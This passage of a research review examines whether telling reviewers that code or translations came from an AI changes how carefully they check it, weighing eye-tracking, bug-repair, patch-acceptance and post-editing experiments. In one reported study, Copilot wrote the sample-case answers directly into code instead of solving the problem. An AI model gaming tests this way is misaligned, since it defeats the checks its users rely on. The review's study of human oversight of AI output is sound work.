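Their estimates are on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate of *b* means that the label multiplies the outcome by e^*b*. For fixation time, e^0.33 is 1.39, an increase of 39%. Converting the other figures in the same way gives:

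| | Estimate (95% interval) | Change with the label | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fixation time | 0.33 (0.09 to 0.56) | 39% longer | 9% to 75% longer |
| Saccade length | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 1% longer | 7% shorter to 11% longer |

Participants looked longer at labeled passages, though the size of the increase is uncertain. The model let the label's effect vary by passage, so 39% may not be the average over all seven.

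The finding of no difference in saccade length is more informative than most null results. Participants' saccades were about 85 to 110 pixels long, so even an 11% change would be about 10 pixels, or half a short word. The label's estimated effect was larger in the two shortest passages, at 20 to 25 pixels, but it lengthened saccades in one and shortened them in the other. Khojah and colleagues found no clear reason for this and consider the effect too small to matter.

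Participants spent most of the extra time on the more demanding code. They looked at a six-line passage with nested conditions for about 15 seconds without the label and 20 with it. On a 25-line passage, the time rose from about 25 seconds to 40. The time barely changed on short, simple passages. For example, a five-line temperature conversion followed the same pattern as the functions above it and needed little study with or without the label.

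Khojah and colleagues conclude that the effect grows with complexity, and they worry about the effort of reviewing the large pull requests that LLMs can now produce. Some of this growth would appear even if the percentage increase stayed the same. A label that adds 39% to looking time adds about two seconds to a five-second passage and ten seconds to a 25-second one. The percentages also rose, from 33% on the six-line passage to 60% on the 25-line one, but seven passages is a small number for establishing a trend. The 60% is also the largest increase, and the largest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high.

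These results are compatible with those of Bertram and colleagues, whose students' total review times varied too much to reveal an extra 15 seconds on one passage. People may have looked in different places in the two studies because Khojah and colleagues supplied no tests. Wary reviewers in their experiment had to study the code, whereas the students reviewing jFreeChart could turn to the tests if they were wary. Repeating the Python experiment with tests would show whether some of the extra attention moves to them.

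### What the reviewers thought they were doing

Khojah and colleagues interviewed each participant for about ten minutes after the reviews. Twenty of the 32 said they had judged labeled and unlabeled code by the same criteria. One engineer with 12 years' experience had soon decided that "it's all code" and that all of it needed careful review.

A reviewer can apply the same criteria to two passages and still take longer over one, so this stated consistency can easily go together with an unconscious pull toward the labeled code. The researchers describe a gap between the two, but their main analysis combined all 32 participants, so it doesn't show how much extra time these 20 spent.

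The other 12 said they had changed their criteria, and the changes matched the mistakes they expected. Those with more trust in AI, including a test manager who trusted LLM-generated code more than human code, expected sound logic but poor style, so they looked at readability and consistency with the rest of the file. The same expectations could explain the split ratings in the jFreeChart experiment. Participants with less trust focused on whether the code did the right thing. A developer with two years' experience worried that AI-generated code could pass automated checks and still be logically wrong, and spent about two minutes on one labeled passage.

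The test manager trusted the source and said they had not paid much attention to labeled code unless they had time to spare, but they took longer over the two labeled files than the two unlabeled ones. A single participant's times could differ for many reasons, though, including the difficulty of the files. Across the participants, Khojah and colleagues found no consistent gaze pattern that separated those who changed their criteria from those who didn't.

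A game developer gave a reason why complex code in particular might take longer. This participant would assume a person probably had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but the same code from an AI would immediately seem odd. The reverse happened when researchers credited GenProg's strange patches to "Bill", whose reputation suffered more than the program's did. One interview remark is weak evidence against an experiment, but reviewers may now have much firmer expectations of LLMs than programmers in 2019 had of an unfamiliar repair tool.

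### Does more time mean a more thorough review?

Khojah and colleagues summarize their results as more time but the same thoroughness. They base the claim about thoroughness on saccade length, reasoning that reviewers' eyes make short jumps when they read line by line and long ones when they skim. This is a reasonable way to detect skimming, but it misses other differences in care.

Suppose a reviewer reads a function line by line, then rereads it to work out what happens if the input is empty. The eye's jumps (saccades) are about the same length both times, so their average length doesn't change, but total fixation time doubles. The second reading makes the review more thorough, yet from these two measures alone it would seem that only the time had increased.

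Other research suggests that the extra time could matter. Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, tracked the eyes of 21 programmers as they searched for faults in how real programs handle memory. The programmers worked from bug reports and could read the code but not run it. Those who failed often looked at the faulty line without recognizing the fault, while those who succeeded returned to the line or spent longer on it.

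These findings support both measures that Khojah and colleagues used, because successful programmers also made shorter jumps between fixations. But the findings don't show that making someone look longer would help them find a fault. A programmer who notices something suspicious will go back to it, so the longer looking may result from the discovery. Smith and colleagues also show how easily people can look at a fault without seeing it. Only about 18% of attempts earned full marks for locating the bug.

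Researchers could learn what reviewers did with the extra time by counting how often they returned to each passage and separating first readings from later ones. Calling the review equally thorough would be misleading if the label mainly led reviewers to reread the difficult lines, but fairer if it mainly slowed their first reading or added glances at the label itself.

### The label was also a highlight and a description

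Khojah and colleagues' label attributed the passage to an LLM, made it stand out, and described what the code was supposed to do. Any of these could have made reviewers look longer.

The editing software highlighted both the labeled code and its header, which also included a banner, the tool's name and the time of generation. Unlabeled passages looked like the rest of the file. *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (2024) cites an experiment by Chi and colleagues in which highlighted areas drew readers' attention whether or not they were important. In *The effect of highlighting on processing and memory*, highlighting the less important parts of a text led people to reread those parts more.

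Gagl (2016), in *Blue hypertext is a good design decision*, measured this effect on single words. Forty students read German sentences in which one word was either plain black or styled with blue type, underlining or both. The styling had no detectable effect on how long they first looked at the word, but they spent more time on it in total because they went back to it. Underlining a black word added about 5% to that total.

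That is much less than 39%, so a highlighting effect of that size would explain only a small part of the result. But an underlined word is far less conspicuous than a highlighted block of code with a banner above it. Highlighting doesn't easily explain why programmers spent almost no extra time on short passages, which were highlighted too. Highlighting may have mattered more in long passages, where there was more to reread, but the experiment can't separate this from distrust of complex AI code.

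Fourteen participants used the prompt, the instruction quoted in the header, in their reviews. Five treated it as a requirement and checked whether the code met it, seven treated it as documentation, and two did both. Those who treated it as a requirement looked back and forth between the prompt and the code, much as Tang and colleagues had seen developers do when repairing code from an AI assistant. Those who treated it as documentation usually read the prompt before the code.

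The prompts showed reviewers what the code was meant to do. In the temperature file, a comment described the function `celsius_to_kelvin` as a conversion to Fahrenheit. The prompt asked for a conversion to Kelvin, which confirmed that the comment, not the function, was wrong. Without the label, a reviewer had to work this out from the function's name and arithmetic. If the prompt helped a reviewer catch the error, the help came from a description of the code's purpose, which human authors can also provide.

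Reading the prompt also takes time. The label added about five seconds to the six-line passage, whose 14-word prompt takes three to four seconds to read at an ordinary speed. If the recorded time includes the header, reading the prompt once could account for most of that increase, but it can't easily account for the extra 15 seconds on the longest passage. The label added almost no time to the short passages, which also had prompts, so either the recorded time excludes the header or participants skipped it when the code was obvious.

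A fairer comparison would use the same highlighting and description in both versions and change only the stated author. One header could credit the code to CodeForgeAI and quote the prompt, while the other could credit a programmer and present the same text as the task that person was given. Any difference in looking time would then come from the stated author. A third version with only the highlighting would show how much of the effect comes from making the passage stand out.

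Naming a programmer in a header on the unlabeled code would also control for the effect of mentioning an author. Participants had reason to assume that a person wrote that code, but nothing prompted them to think about the author. Their extra time on labeled code could therefore be a response to any reminder of where code comes from. Some participants said they review pull requests from familiar or senior colleagues less thoroughly, so the result might also depend on which programmer the header named.

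The label may have moved attention within a file instead of adding to it. Participants had at most ten minutes per file, so someone who spent an extra 15 seconds on a highlighted passage might have spent 15 seconds less on the code around it. The analysis covers only the seven passages, so it doesn't show whether labeling one part of a file reduced attention to the rest. That would matter to a company that labels AI-generated code, because the unlabeled code can contain bugs too.

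Khojah and colleagues planted faults, such as a wrong variable or a call to the wrong function, in both labeled and unlabeled code. They told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and they did not score who found which faults. But participants commented on each file and either approved it or asked for changes. Matching those comments to the faults would show whether the people who looked longer at labeled code were also more likely to find its faults.

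## Do reviewers catch more errors when they know that a machine made the work?

Very few experiments have tested whether reviewers find more faults in work when they know that a machine made it. In a small one, programmers who knew that an AI tool had written some code fixed more of its bugs. In a much larger one, labeling a suggestion "human" or "AI" had no reliable effect on whether reviewers accepted it, but that experiment could easily have missed an improvement as large as the one in the small experiment.

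To test this directly, researchers must record which known errors each reviewer finds and how often reviewers object to sound work. Some have planted errors in identical work but measured something else, such as how long reviewers looked at it or how many comments they made.

### Repairing Copilot's bugs

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the small experiment in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*. They had GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, write parts of three small Java programs: a search for the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers, a calculator, and a zoo management system. They worded their requests so that Copilot's code would contain bugs, 12 in all. One bug in the zoo program gave lions feathers instead of fur.

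The 28 participants came from a university community, and 12 of them had only just finished an introductory Java course. They had 20 minutes per program to find and repair the faults, and all of them could use Copilot for help. Half knew from the start that Copilot had written the code. The other half heard nothing about its origin, and 11 of those 14 said afterward that they had not realized an AI wrote it. The averages were:

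| | Knew the source | Did not know | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
| Uses of code-tracing tools per task | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Uses of Copilot per task | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |
| Fixation time per task | 254 seconds | 207 seconds | 0.050 |
| Self-reported effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |

People who knew the source fixed about seven of the 12 bugs on average, and the others fixed slightly more than five. The informed group did better on eight bugs, worse on one and equally well on three, so no single bug explains the difference.

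The size of the benefit is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the p-value, runs from about half a percentage point to 26 points. With groups this small, a difference must reach almost 13 points to be significant, so any significant result will look large. A larger replication would probably find a smaller benefit.

The researchers also compared the groups on roughly two dozen measures, of which one or two would typically pass the 5% significance threshold by chance alone. Four passed it, and fixation time was right at the threshold. That is more than chance would usually produce, but the five results are not independent evidence because the measures overlap. For example, people who search for longer also tend to report more effort.

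The informed group seems to have fixed more bugs mainly by working harder. Their fixation time was 23% longer and they fixed 29% more bugs, so they fixed bugs at nearly the same rate per minute of looking.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the informed participants also directed their attention better, by concentrating on the comments that had served as Copilot's instructions. They report a ratio of time on code to time on comments of 0.233 for the informed group and 0.179 for the others, which would mean that the informed group spent relatively less time on the comments and that both groups spent at least four times as long on comments as on code. The ratio is probably inverted, in which case the informed group did spend relatively more time on the comments.

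Even so, people with a higher ratio fixed only slightly more bugs (a correlation of 0.10, p = 0.066). But a correlation that small among 28 people would have a p-value of about 0.6. The reported value roughly fits an analysis that counted each person's attempt at each bug as a separate observation, which overstates the evidence.

Knowing the source may also help people make sense of strange code. In the grid program, Copilot had written the answers to the sample cases directly into the code instead of solving the general problem. The unexplained numbers confused one participant, who thought they had some special meaning before realizing that the AI had copied the example output. Someone who already suspects an AI of such shortcuts might recognize the copied output sooner.

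These findings are about fixing errors, which is not quite the same as catching them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* makes this distinction when contrasting the experiment with research on approving pull requests. A participant could notice a bug but run out of time to fix it, or could fix one without noticing it by replacing the code that contained it. Some participants threw out large parts of Copilot's code and wrote their own.

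The informed group also used Copilot almost twice as often, perhaps because hearing its name reminded them that they could. Some of their extra repairs may therefore have come from Copilot's help, which would be less useful to a reviewer who only has to approve a change or object to it.

The experiment also could not measure false alarms, because every section of code participants had to check contained at least one bug. If knowing the source only made them more suspicious of everything, they would still have fixed more bugs. At work, where much of the code is sound, the same suspicion would also waste time and lead to needless changes.

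*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats this experiment as strong evidence for telling reviewers where code came from, while noting that it used short pieces of code in a laboratory. The experiment is the best evidence that such information helps, but it had only 28 participants, and the code they repaired always had bugs, so it can't establish that reviewers in general would catch more errors.

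### Accepting a faulty suggestion

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* used a task closer to ordinary code review. Each of its 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed correction, which was right for some participants and wrong for others. Participants accepted wrong corrections significantly more often when the code was complex (p < 0.05). The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions or on the effect of complexity.

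How much this says about the label depends on how large an effect the experiment could have detected. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. When two groups are the same size, the smallest difference that meets this standard is approximately:

difference = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here *n* is the number of people in each group and *p* is the share who accept the correction. The 2.8 is 1.96, for the 5% significance threshold, plus 0.84, for the 80% chance of passing it.

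Suppose that the participants were evenly divided between the two labels, between right and wrong corrections, and between simple and complex code, and that about half of them accepted. The formula, and its equivalent for comparing two differences, then gives these results:

| What the experiment compares | People per group | Smallest difference with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| "Human" and "AI" labels, all decisions | 192 | 14 points |
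| "Human" and "AI" labels, wrong corrections only | 96 | 20 points |
| The label's effect in simple and complex code, wrong corrections only | 48 | 40 points |

The middle row matters most for error detection because only people who saw a wrong correction had an error to catch. The limit in that row would be lower if few reviewers accepted wrong corrections. For example, it would drop from 20 points to 16 at an acceptance rate of 20%.

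A company might care a great deal about a label that cut the acceptance of wrong corrections from 50% to 40%. On the same assumptions, an experiment of this size would fail to detect that improvement about seven times in ten. It would also fail to detect a 13-point improvement, like the one Tang and colleagues found, slightly more than half the time. The two results are therefore compatible, even though only one experiment found a benefit.

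Combining all the decisions gives larger groups, but it can hide a change in suspicion. If reviewers reject more wrong corrections and also more right ones, the two effects cancel out. Analyzing the two kinds of correction separately avoids this but halves the number of participants in each comparison.

The experiment provides even less evidence on whether a label matters more in complex code. Khojah and colleagues found that an LLM label added the most looking time on complex passages. If the extra time helps, the label should also prevent the most mistakes there. But the experiment could reliably detect this only if the label's effect differed enormously, by around 40 points, between simple and complex code.

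With 96 people per group, an observed difference has to be about 14 points to reach significance. In this sample, complexity probably made at least that much difference, but the label made less. The label probably didn't have a very large effect on these reviewers, though it could have had a moderate one in either direction.

Detecting a 5-point change in the acceptance of wrong corrections would take about 1,570 people per label, each judging one wrong correction. Having each person judge many corrections would require far fewer people. Bertram and colleagues collected several decisions per person, but they had only ten students, so we can learn very little from their accuracy figures.

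### A label that makes reviewers more trusting

A source label can change reviewers' decisions without making them better judges of the work. In *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) asked 72 master's students in computer science to adopt or reject security patches, all produced by automated program repair tools.

Machine-generated patches need careful checking, even when the tool specializes in security. The researchers cite an evaluation of ten plausible patches from one such tool, SeqTrans. Four were correct, three closed the security hole but broke something else, and three did not close the hole.

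In the first round, the students believed that all the tools were general-purpose. The researchers then told them that some of the patches came from a tool designed for security, and measured whether the students changed their decisions. They correctly identified the security tool to one group, but told the other group that a general-purpose tool was the security tool.

After hearing this, the students made significantly more switches to the supposed security tool's patches, whether or not those patches were correct. This looks like a change in response bias, the general readiness to object or accept, as in this invented example:

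| | Faulty patches rejected | Sound patches rejected | Discrimination (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the label | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After the label | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

These reviewers adopt more of the tool's sound patches and more of its faulty ones, and are no better at telling the two apart.

Papotti and colleagues also found that the students identified wrong patches more easily than correct ones. They had predicted this and saw it as a sign that human review can protect against large mistakes. But a general tendency to reject patches would produce the same result, even if the students couldn't tell wrong patches from correct ones. A student who rejects 80% of patches at random will identify 80% of the wrong ones and only 20% of the correct ones.

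The way the experiment introduced the label may have exaggerated its effect. Students made a decision, learned something new about the source and then could reconsider, so they may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to use the information. Both groups heard about a security tool, so the experiment can't show how many students would have changed their minds on a second look anyway. However, a second look alone wouldn't explain a move toward the named tool. The researchers also published their design in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a chance result.

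The students were choosing between machines, so the experiment doesn't show what a human or machine label would do. The researchers also say they had too little evidence to distinguish "true" claims from "bogus" ones. Still, reviewers who trust a specialized tool's bad patches as well as its good ones might, for the same reason, distrust an AI's good code as well as its bad code.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* similarly found that readers rated headlines as less accurate when a label said that AI had generated them, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. Doubting true headlines doesn't help readers spot false ones. But code reviewers can trace the logic or run a test, so a label that prompts them to check might improve their judgment as well as make them more suspicious. Tang and colleagues' informed participants did search more, but the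 experiment included no sound code, so we can't tell whether their judgment improved.

### Errors that nobody counted

Several other experiments came close to measuring error detection. In *Human or machine?*, Cao and Zhou (2026) asked 60 master's students in translation to rate and edit two English-to-Chinese translations, one by a person and one by an AI. Half the students saw the true labels and half saw them swapped, so each translation appeared under both labels.

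The students edited more when the translation was labeled "AI". They also trusted it less and rated it more cautiously, and Cao and Zhou conclude that the label made them more sensitive to errors. The extra editing is an important exception, since neither the Bologna students nor Daems and Macken's professionals edited machine translations more under that label.

It is harder to show that reviewers notice more errors than to show that they edit more. Cao and Zhou's quantitative measures were the number of revisions and the quality ratings. Some of the extra revisions may have been unnecessary, and a student who expects an AI to make mistakes may describe an edit made to suit their taste as a correction.

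The earlier translation experiments don't fill this gap. In Daems and Macken's experiment, the label with the higher quality scores differed by kind of text. The Bologna students did better on one faulty sentence under the "human" label, but that difference could easily be chance.

Khojah and colleagues did not score whether participants found the faults planted in the code. They cite earlier eye-tracking research by Chandrika and colleagues, in which people who looked longer at buggy code also found more bugs. However, finding a bug may make people look longer.

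The largest experiment of this kind is *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), in which 447 Microsoft software engineers reviewed the same four code changes. Three of the changes contained a total of eight planted bugs, and the fourth contained none. In each change's description, the researchers stated either that its author had used AI to help generate the code or that the author had not. They also varied the author's job title between the most junior level and a senior one.

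Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. For ratings of the author's competence, the 95% interval ran from a penalty of 0.13 to a benefit of 0.06, where 1 is about one standard deviation, so any penalty was small. Engineers rated identical code lower when it was attributed to a junior author, but the author's job title didn't affect the number of comments either.

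Some engineers may never have noticed the sentence about AI, and Butler and colleagues did not ask them directly whether they had. Optional written feedback mentioned AI in 12% of responses when the author had used it and 3% when the author had not, so at least some engineers had read the sentence. The researchers did ask for the author's job level, and only 48% of answers matched the one on the screen, though the researchers think many engineers gave their own opinion of the author's skill instead.

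The disclosure was also milder than a "machine" label, because it named a human author who had used AI as a tool and was still responsible for the result. A reviewer might treat that code differently from a change that an AI agent wrote and submitted by itself.

The number of comments is a poor measure of how many errors reviewers catch. An engineer who makes three remarks about variable names scores higher than one who finds the most serious bug and says nothing else. Some engineers left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the experiment the researchers started requiring at least one. This rule applied to 45% of the reviews, and some engineers probably commented only so that they could continue.

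The same comments could still provide the best available test of error detection. Engineers attached them to particular lines, so researchers could check which ones identified a planted bug. With eight bugs and 447 engineers, there were 3,576 chances to catch an error, about half of them with each version of the disclosure. If these chances were independent, the comparison would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 5 percentage points. The smallest detectable difference would actually be somewhat larger, because an engineer who finds one bug is more likely to find the next. Researchers could also estimate false alarms from mistaken bug reports on the fourth change, which had no planted bugs.

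## Why might the same label raise scrutiny in one setting and lower it in another?

In Daems and Macken's study, professional translators changed a machine translation less when they knew a machine had produced it. In contrast, students in Cao and Zhou's study edited more under an "AI" label, and programmers in Khojah and colleagues' study looked longer at code labeled as AI-written. These differences could come from what reviewers think the task is, which mistakes they expect, how they feel about machines, how experienced they are, or whether they think a person will have to answer for the work. Several of these causes can operate at once, but they would produce different patterns of results.

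### The label as an instruction

Post-editing guidelines usually tell translators to keep as much of the machine's output as possible. This creates pressure, according to do Carmo and Moorkens, to accept an adequate sentence instead of searching for the best one. Revisers are freer to improve the style. If translators mainly associate the word "machine" with the post-editing rules, they should edit less under that label, and the difference in editing between labels should disappear when everyone gets the same explicit instructions.

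Instructions alone can greatly change how much post-editors edit. In a chapter on preferential changes, meaning edits beyond what the guidelines call for, Nitzke and Gros reproduce two sets of post-editing instructions. The "light" version accepts imperfect grammar and wrong terminology as long as the meaning is clear, while the "full" version requires correct grammar and key terms. The Bologna students' sentence about "Haloalkane reactions" needed a different term and two plurals. A post-editor properly following the light instructions could leave it unchanged and score an HTER (edit rate) of 0, while one properly following the full instructions would correct it and score 57.

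This explanation fits the two main translation experiments fairly well. Scansani and colleagues gave both groups the same instructions and found no difference in editing, though their experiment was too small to rule one out. The professional translators in Daems and Macken's study edited a machine translation more when they thought they were revising a human one, which could reflect the habits they had learned for each task.

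This explanation does not account for why Cao and Zhou's students edited more under the "AI" label, or why Daems and Macken's human translations were better after revision when translators thought they were post-editing. It also explains little about code review, where reviewers have no widely shared rule to leave AI code alone. The closest thing to an instruction in Khojah and colleagues' experiment was the prompt quoted in the label, which some participants treated as a list of requirements.

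Explicit instructions may also fail to override habits. Nitzke and Gros describe an experiment by Mellinger and Shreve in which nine participants worked with stored translations and were told to leave a segment alone if it needed no changes. They changed 60% of the segments that were already right and 74% of those that needed work. Treating these figures as false alarms and hits gives a d′ of about 0.4, so the participants were poor at judging which segments to leave alone. Mellinger and Shreve think that translators form their own version of a sentence and then edit the existing one toward it. The same may have happened in Li and Daems's experiment, where students often rewrote correct passages even though the revision and post-editing guidelines both asked them to keep as much as possible.

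Researchers could separate the label from the instructions by varying both. Everyone would receive the same machine translation, with a random label and a random set of instructions. If the label works only by implying instructions, the average edit rates might look like these invented ones:

| Instructions | "Human" label | "Machine" label |
|---|---|---|
| "Check this translation" | 18 | 12 |
| Keep as much as possible | 11 | 11 |
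| Make it read as well as possible | 20 | 20 |

The label affects editing in the top row, where translators have to decide for themselves what the task requires, but not where the instructions are clear. If distrust of machines were causing the extra edits, the "machine" figure would be higher in every row.

### Expectations about errors

Reviewers may look for the mistakes they associate with each source, and translator training encourages this. *Comparing L2 translation, translation revision, and post-editing competences in translation trainees* (Robert, Schrijver and Ureel, 2023) cites a comparison that treats knowledge of typical human errors as part of revision skill and knowledge of typical machine errors as part of post-editing skill.

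If this is how labels work, a label changes which errors reviewers find, and its effect on the total depends on the text. Suppose that a "machine" label makes reviewers better at catching errors of meaning and worse at catching typing slips:

| | "Human" label | "Machine" label |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning errors caught | 50% | 70% |
| Typing slips caught | 60% | 40% |
| Total caught in a text with 8 meaning errors and 2 slips | 5.2 | 6.4 |
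| Total caught in a text with 2 meaning errors and 8 slips | 5.8 | 4.6 |

In these invented figures, the "machine" label helps with one text and hurts with the other, although the reviewers behave the same way both times. Two sound experiments could therefore reach opposite conclusions just because their texts contained different errors.

The best evidence that reviewers look for the errors they expect from the stated source comes from interviews. Twelve of Khojah and colleagues' 32 participants said they had judged AI-labeled code by different criteria, which matched the faults they expected. The translation results fit this explanation less well. A true label should help reviewers find the errors that are there, yet Daems and Macken's translators did better with false labels. Only one of the students who recognized Li and Daems's human-translated essay as human work pointed out its spelling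 mistake.

Reviewers can also notice an error without being able to fix it. In *Measuring translation revision competence and post-editing competence in translation trainees* (2022), Robert, Schrijver and Ureel gave 11 students a human translation containing 13 planted errors and a machine translation with 16 errors of its own. The students corrected 63% of the errors in the human translation and 26% of those in the machine translation. They had tried to correct 66% and 48% respectively, so in the machine translation they often changed a faulty passage without fixing it. The texts and errors were different, and the students spent 88 minutes on the human translation but only 53 on the machine one, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of a label. It does suggest that a label may direct reviewers to the right passage without leading to a better text.

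### General attitudes to machines

Psychologists have found both a reluctance to rely on machines and a preference for them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes the reluctance. Participants could earn money from accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would perform, and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though they had seen it do better than the person. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

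Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

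The findings conflict partly because participants in the aversion experiments had usually seen the machine make mistakes, while those in the appreciation experiments had not. The kind of task also matters. In a meta-analysis of 163 studies, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that people favor AI when they consider it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise tend to prefer a person. This could explain why a "machine" label lowers ratings of poems, and of a translation for a vulnerable worker, more reliably than ratings of code.

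How these attitudes affect checking is less clear. Participants in the forecasting experiments could not look up the right answer, whereas a reviewer can compare a translation with the original or trace what a program does. Reviewers can also change output they dislike. In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Aversion may therefore be weaker among people whose job is to correct a machine's output.

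If aversion affects reviewers, the gap between labels should widen during a session as they find mistakes. Ryan and colleagues saw the reverse. Trust in the supposed programmer "Bill" fell sharply, while trust in the repair program hardly changed. Simple aversion also can't explain why Daems and Macken's professionals changed less of a text they knew came from a machine. Cao and Zhou's results fit aversion better, since their students trusted the "AI" translation less and edited it more.

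Many programmers believe that distrust makes them more careful. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and drew a sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. A language model tagged passages in the sample, and the researchers used the tags to build a theory of how AI is changing code review. One of its propositions is that skepticism toward AI code leads to deeper review, which finds more problems but takes longer. One developer described reading every line "like it's a puzzle". But the theory also holds that AI code often looks polished, which may lead reviewers to relax, and that they can become suspicious again when they notice a tool giving different answers from one run to the next.

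These are practitioners' opinions, and Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as something to test. They warn that such writing overrepresents outspoken early adopters and includes companies promoting their products. Nobody timed the reviews or counted the bugs, so a developer's claim to read every line may well be true but is unverified.

On GitHub, by contrast, the researchers found that projects merged pull requests from AI agents several times faster than human ones, with less discussion even per line of code. If skepticism were the main influence on reviewers, the agents' pull requests should have taken longer. But the agents' changes differed from the human ones, and the theory also predicts that a large volume of AI code will make reviews shallower, so these records can't show whether a skeptical reviewer checks a given change more carefully. To find out, researchers could measure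 reviewers' skepticism beforehand, then randomly label identical code as AI- or human-written.

### Experience with the craft and with the tool

The evidence doesn't indicate whether experienced reviewers respond more or less strongly to a label than novices do. They might respond more strongly because they have firmer habits for each kind of work, or less strongly because they can judge the work itself. In translation, the label affected the professionals in Daems and Macken's study but not the Bologna students. In Ryan and colleagues' code experiment, it significantly affected the students' ratings of the patches but not the professionals'.

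In advice experiments, Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly made forecasts gave an algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. An expert who ignores a "machine" label may be judging the work on its merits, or may just be overconfident.

Novices may also be more easily impressed by the result. In *To Use or Not to Use MT?* (2023), trainees in legal translation regarded machine translation as reliable but in need of revision, and using it tended to raise the less experienced trainees' opinion of their finished text. These findings come from questionnaires and don't show that the trainees checked less, but someone who already thinks a text is good has less reason to keep checking it.

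Experience with a particular tool should bring reviewers' expectations closer to its error rate. A "machine" label would then raise scrutiny for an unreliable tool and lower it for a reliable one. The Bologna students had taken practical classes in machine translation, and Scansani and colleagues think the students' constructive attitude may be explained by their knowledge of its strengths and limits. Results with one tool may not apply to another, or even to a later version of the same tool.

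Studies of real projects conflict on whether people become more or less careful as they get used to AI code. Agarwal and colleagues found that over 50% of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but that by early 2026 this share had fallen toward the rate for human pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. Yu and colleagues, whom they cite, found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

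Both could be right. Suppose 100 reviewers check half of the agent pull requests they receive, and a year later they check only 40%. By then, 300 new, more cautious reviewers have joined, and they check 95%. If everyone receives the same number, the overall share checked rises from 50% to 81%, even though the original reviewers check less than before. Measuring how experience changes reviewers therefore requires records that follow the same people over time.

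### The person behind the work

A human author can take offense at being corrected. Riondel conducted 45 interviews for *The translator–reviser relationship in specialised translation*, mostly with translators and revisers in Switzerland. Several translators found it upsetting to have a colleague revise their work, and the head of one department called corrections in red "always an attack". Interviewees mentioned conflicts over revision in most of the workplaces studied. Revisers also often have to explain their changes. In one department, the translator reads the translation aloud while the reviser follows the original, so the reviser has to justify each change on the spot.

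Knowing that a colleague will see the corrections could discourage needless edits, but it could also make a reviser reluctant to raise a real problem. Either effect would lead people to edit more freely under a "machine" label. Daems and Macken found the opposite for machine translations, but their translators had no reason to fear upsetting a colleague they would never meet. Riondel's interviews show that revision can hurt feelings, but they don't measure whether revisers hold back because of it.

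A reviewer can also ask a human author what they meant. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, having no one to ask makes AI code slower and more tiring to review, and harder to judge. Khojah and colleagues' participants spent longer on complex code labeled as AI-generated, but they couldn't question the author of the unlabeled code either, so getting answers can't explain the difference. They may have given a human author the benefit of the doubt, as one of them said in an interview, and assumed that strange code had a purpose.

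Responsibility could have a similar effect. Do Carmo and Moorkens stress that the post-editor alone is responsible for the final text of a machine translation, whereas a human translator shares responsibility with the reviser. Sole responsibility should make people more careful with machine work. Some practitioners want to preserve this care by keeping a person accountable for AI code as well. One article quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* recommends banning "the AI did it" as an excuse. If reviewers mainly care whether a person is responsible, that could also explain why disclosing AI help made no detectable difference in Butler and colleagues' experiment, where every change had a human author.

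On GitHub, it can be hard to say who the author of an agent's pull request is. In 40% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent for it, while 22% of human pull requests had no independent review. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent pull requests seemed to get more independent review than human ones if they counted this developer as an independent reviewer, but got less if they counted the developer as the author.

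Information about a human author can affect where reviewers look without changing their decisions. Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, had 37 students review six patches to jFreeChart, the charting project that Bertram and colleagues also used. They varied whether the stated author was a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a more junior one paid $40, and whether the patch had high or low priority.

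| | Senior author | Junior author |
|---|---|---|
| Time per patch | 429 seconds | 420 seconds |
| Patches accepted | 54% | 57% |
| Correct decisions | 68% | 65% |

None of these differences is significant. The margin of error for the difference in time is roughly 40 seconds, so the stated seniority probably didn't change review time by more than about 50 seconds. However, the students spent 43 seconds longer on patches labeled high-priority (p = 0.04), which shows that a label can affect review time without mentioning the author.

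Students gave a larger share of their attention to the relevant functions when the author was senior. The printed F values and p-values don't match, as in Bertram and colleagues' paper, but this result remains significant if the only error is that the degrees of freedom are in the wrong place.

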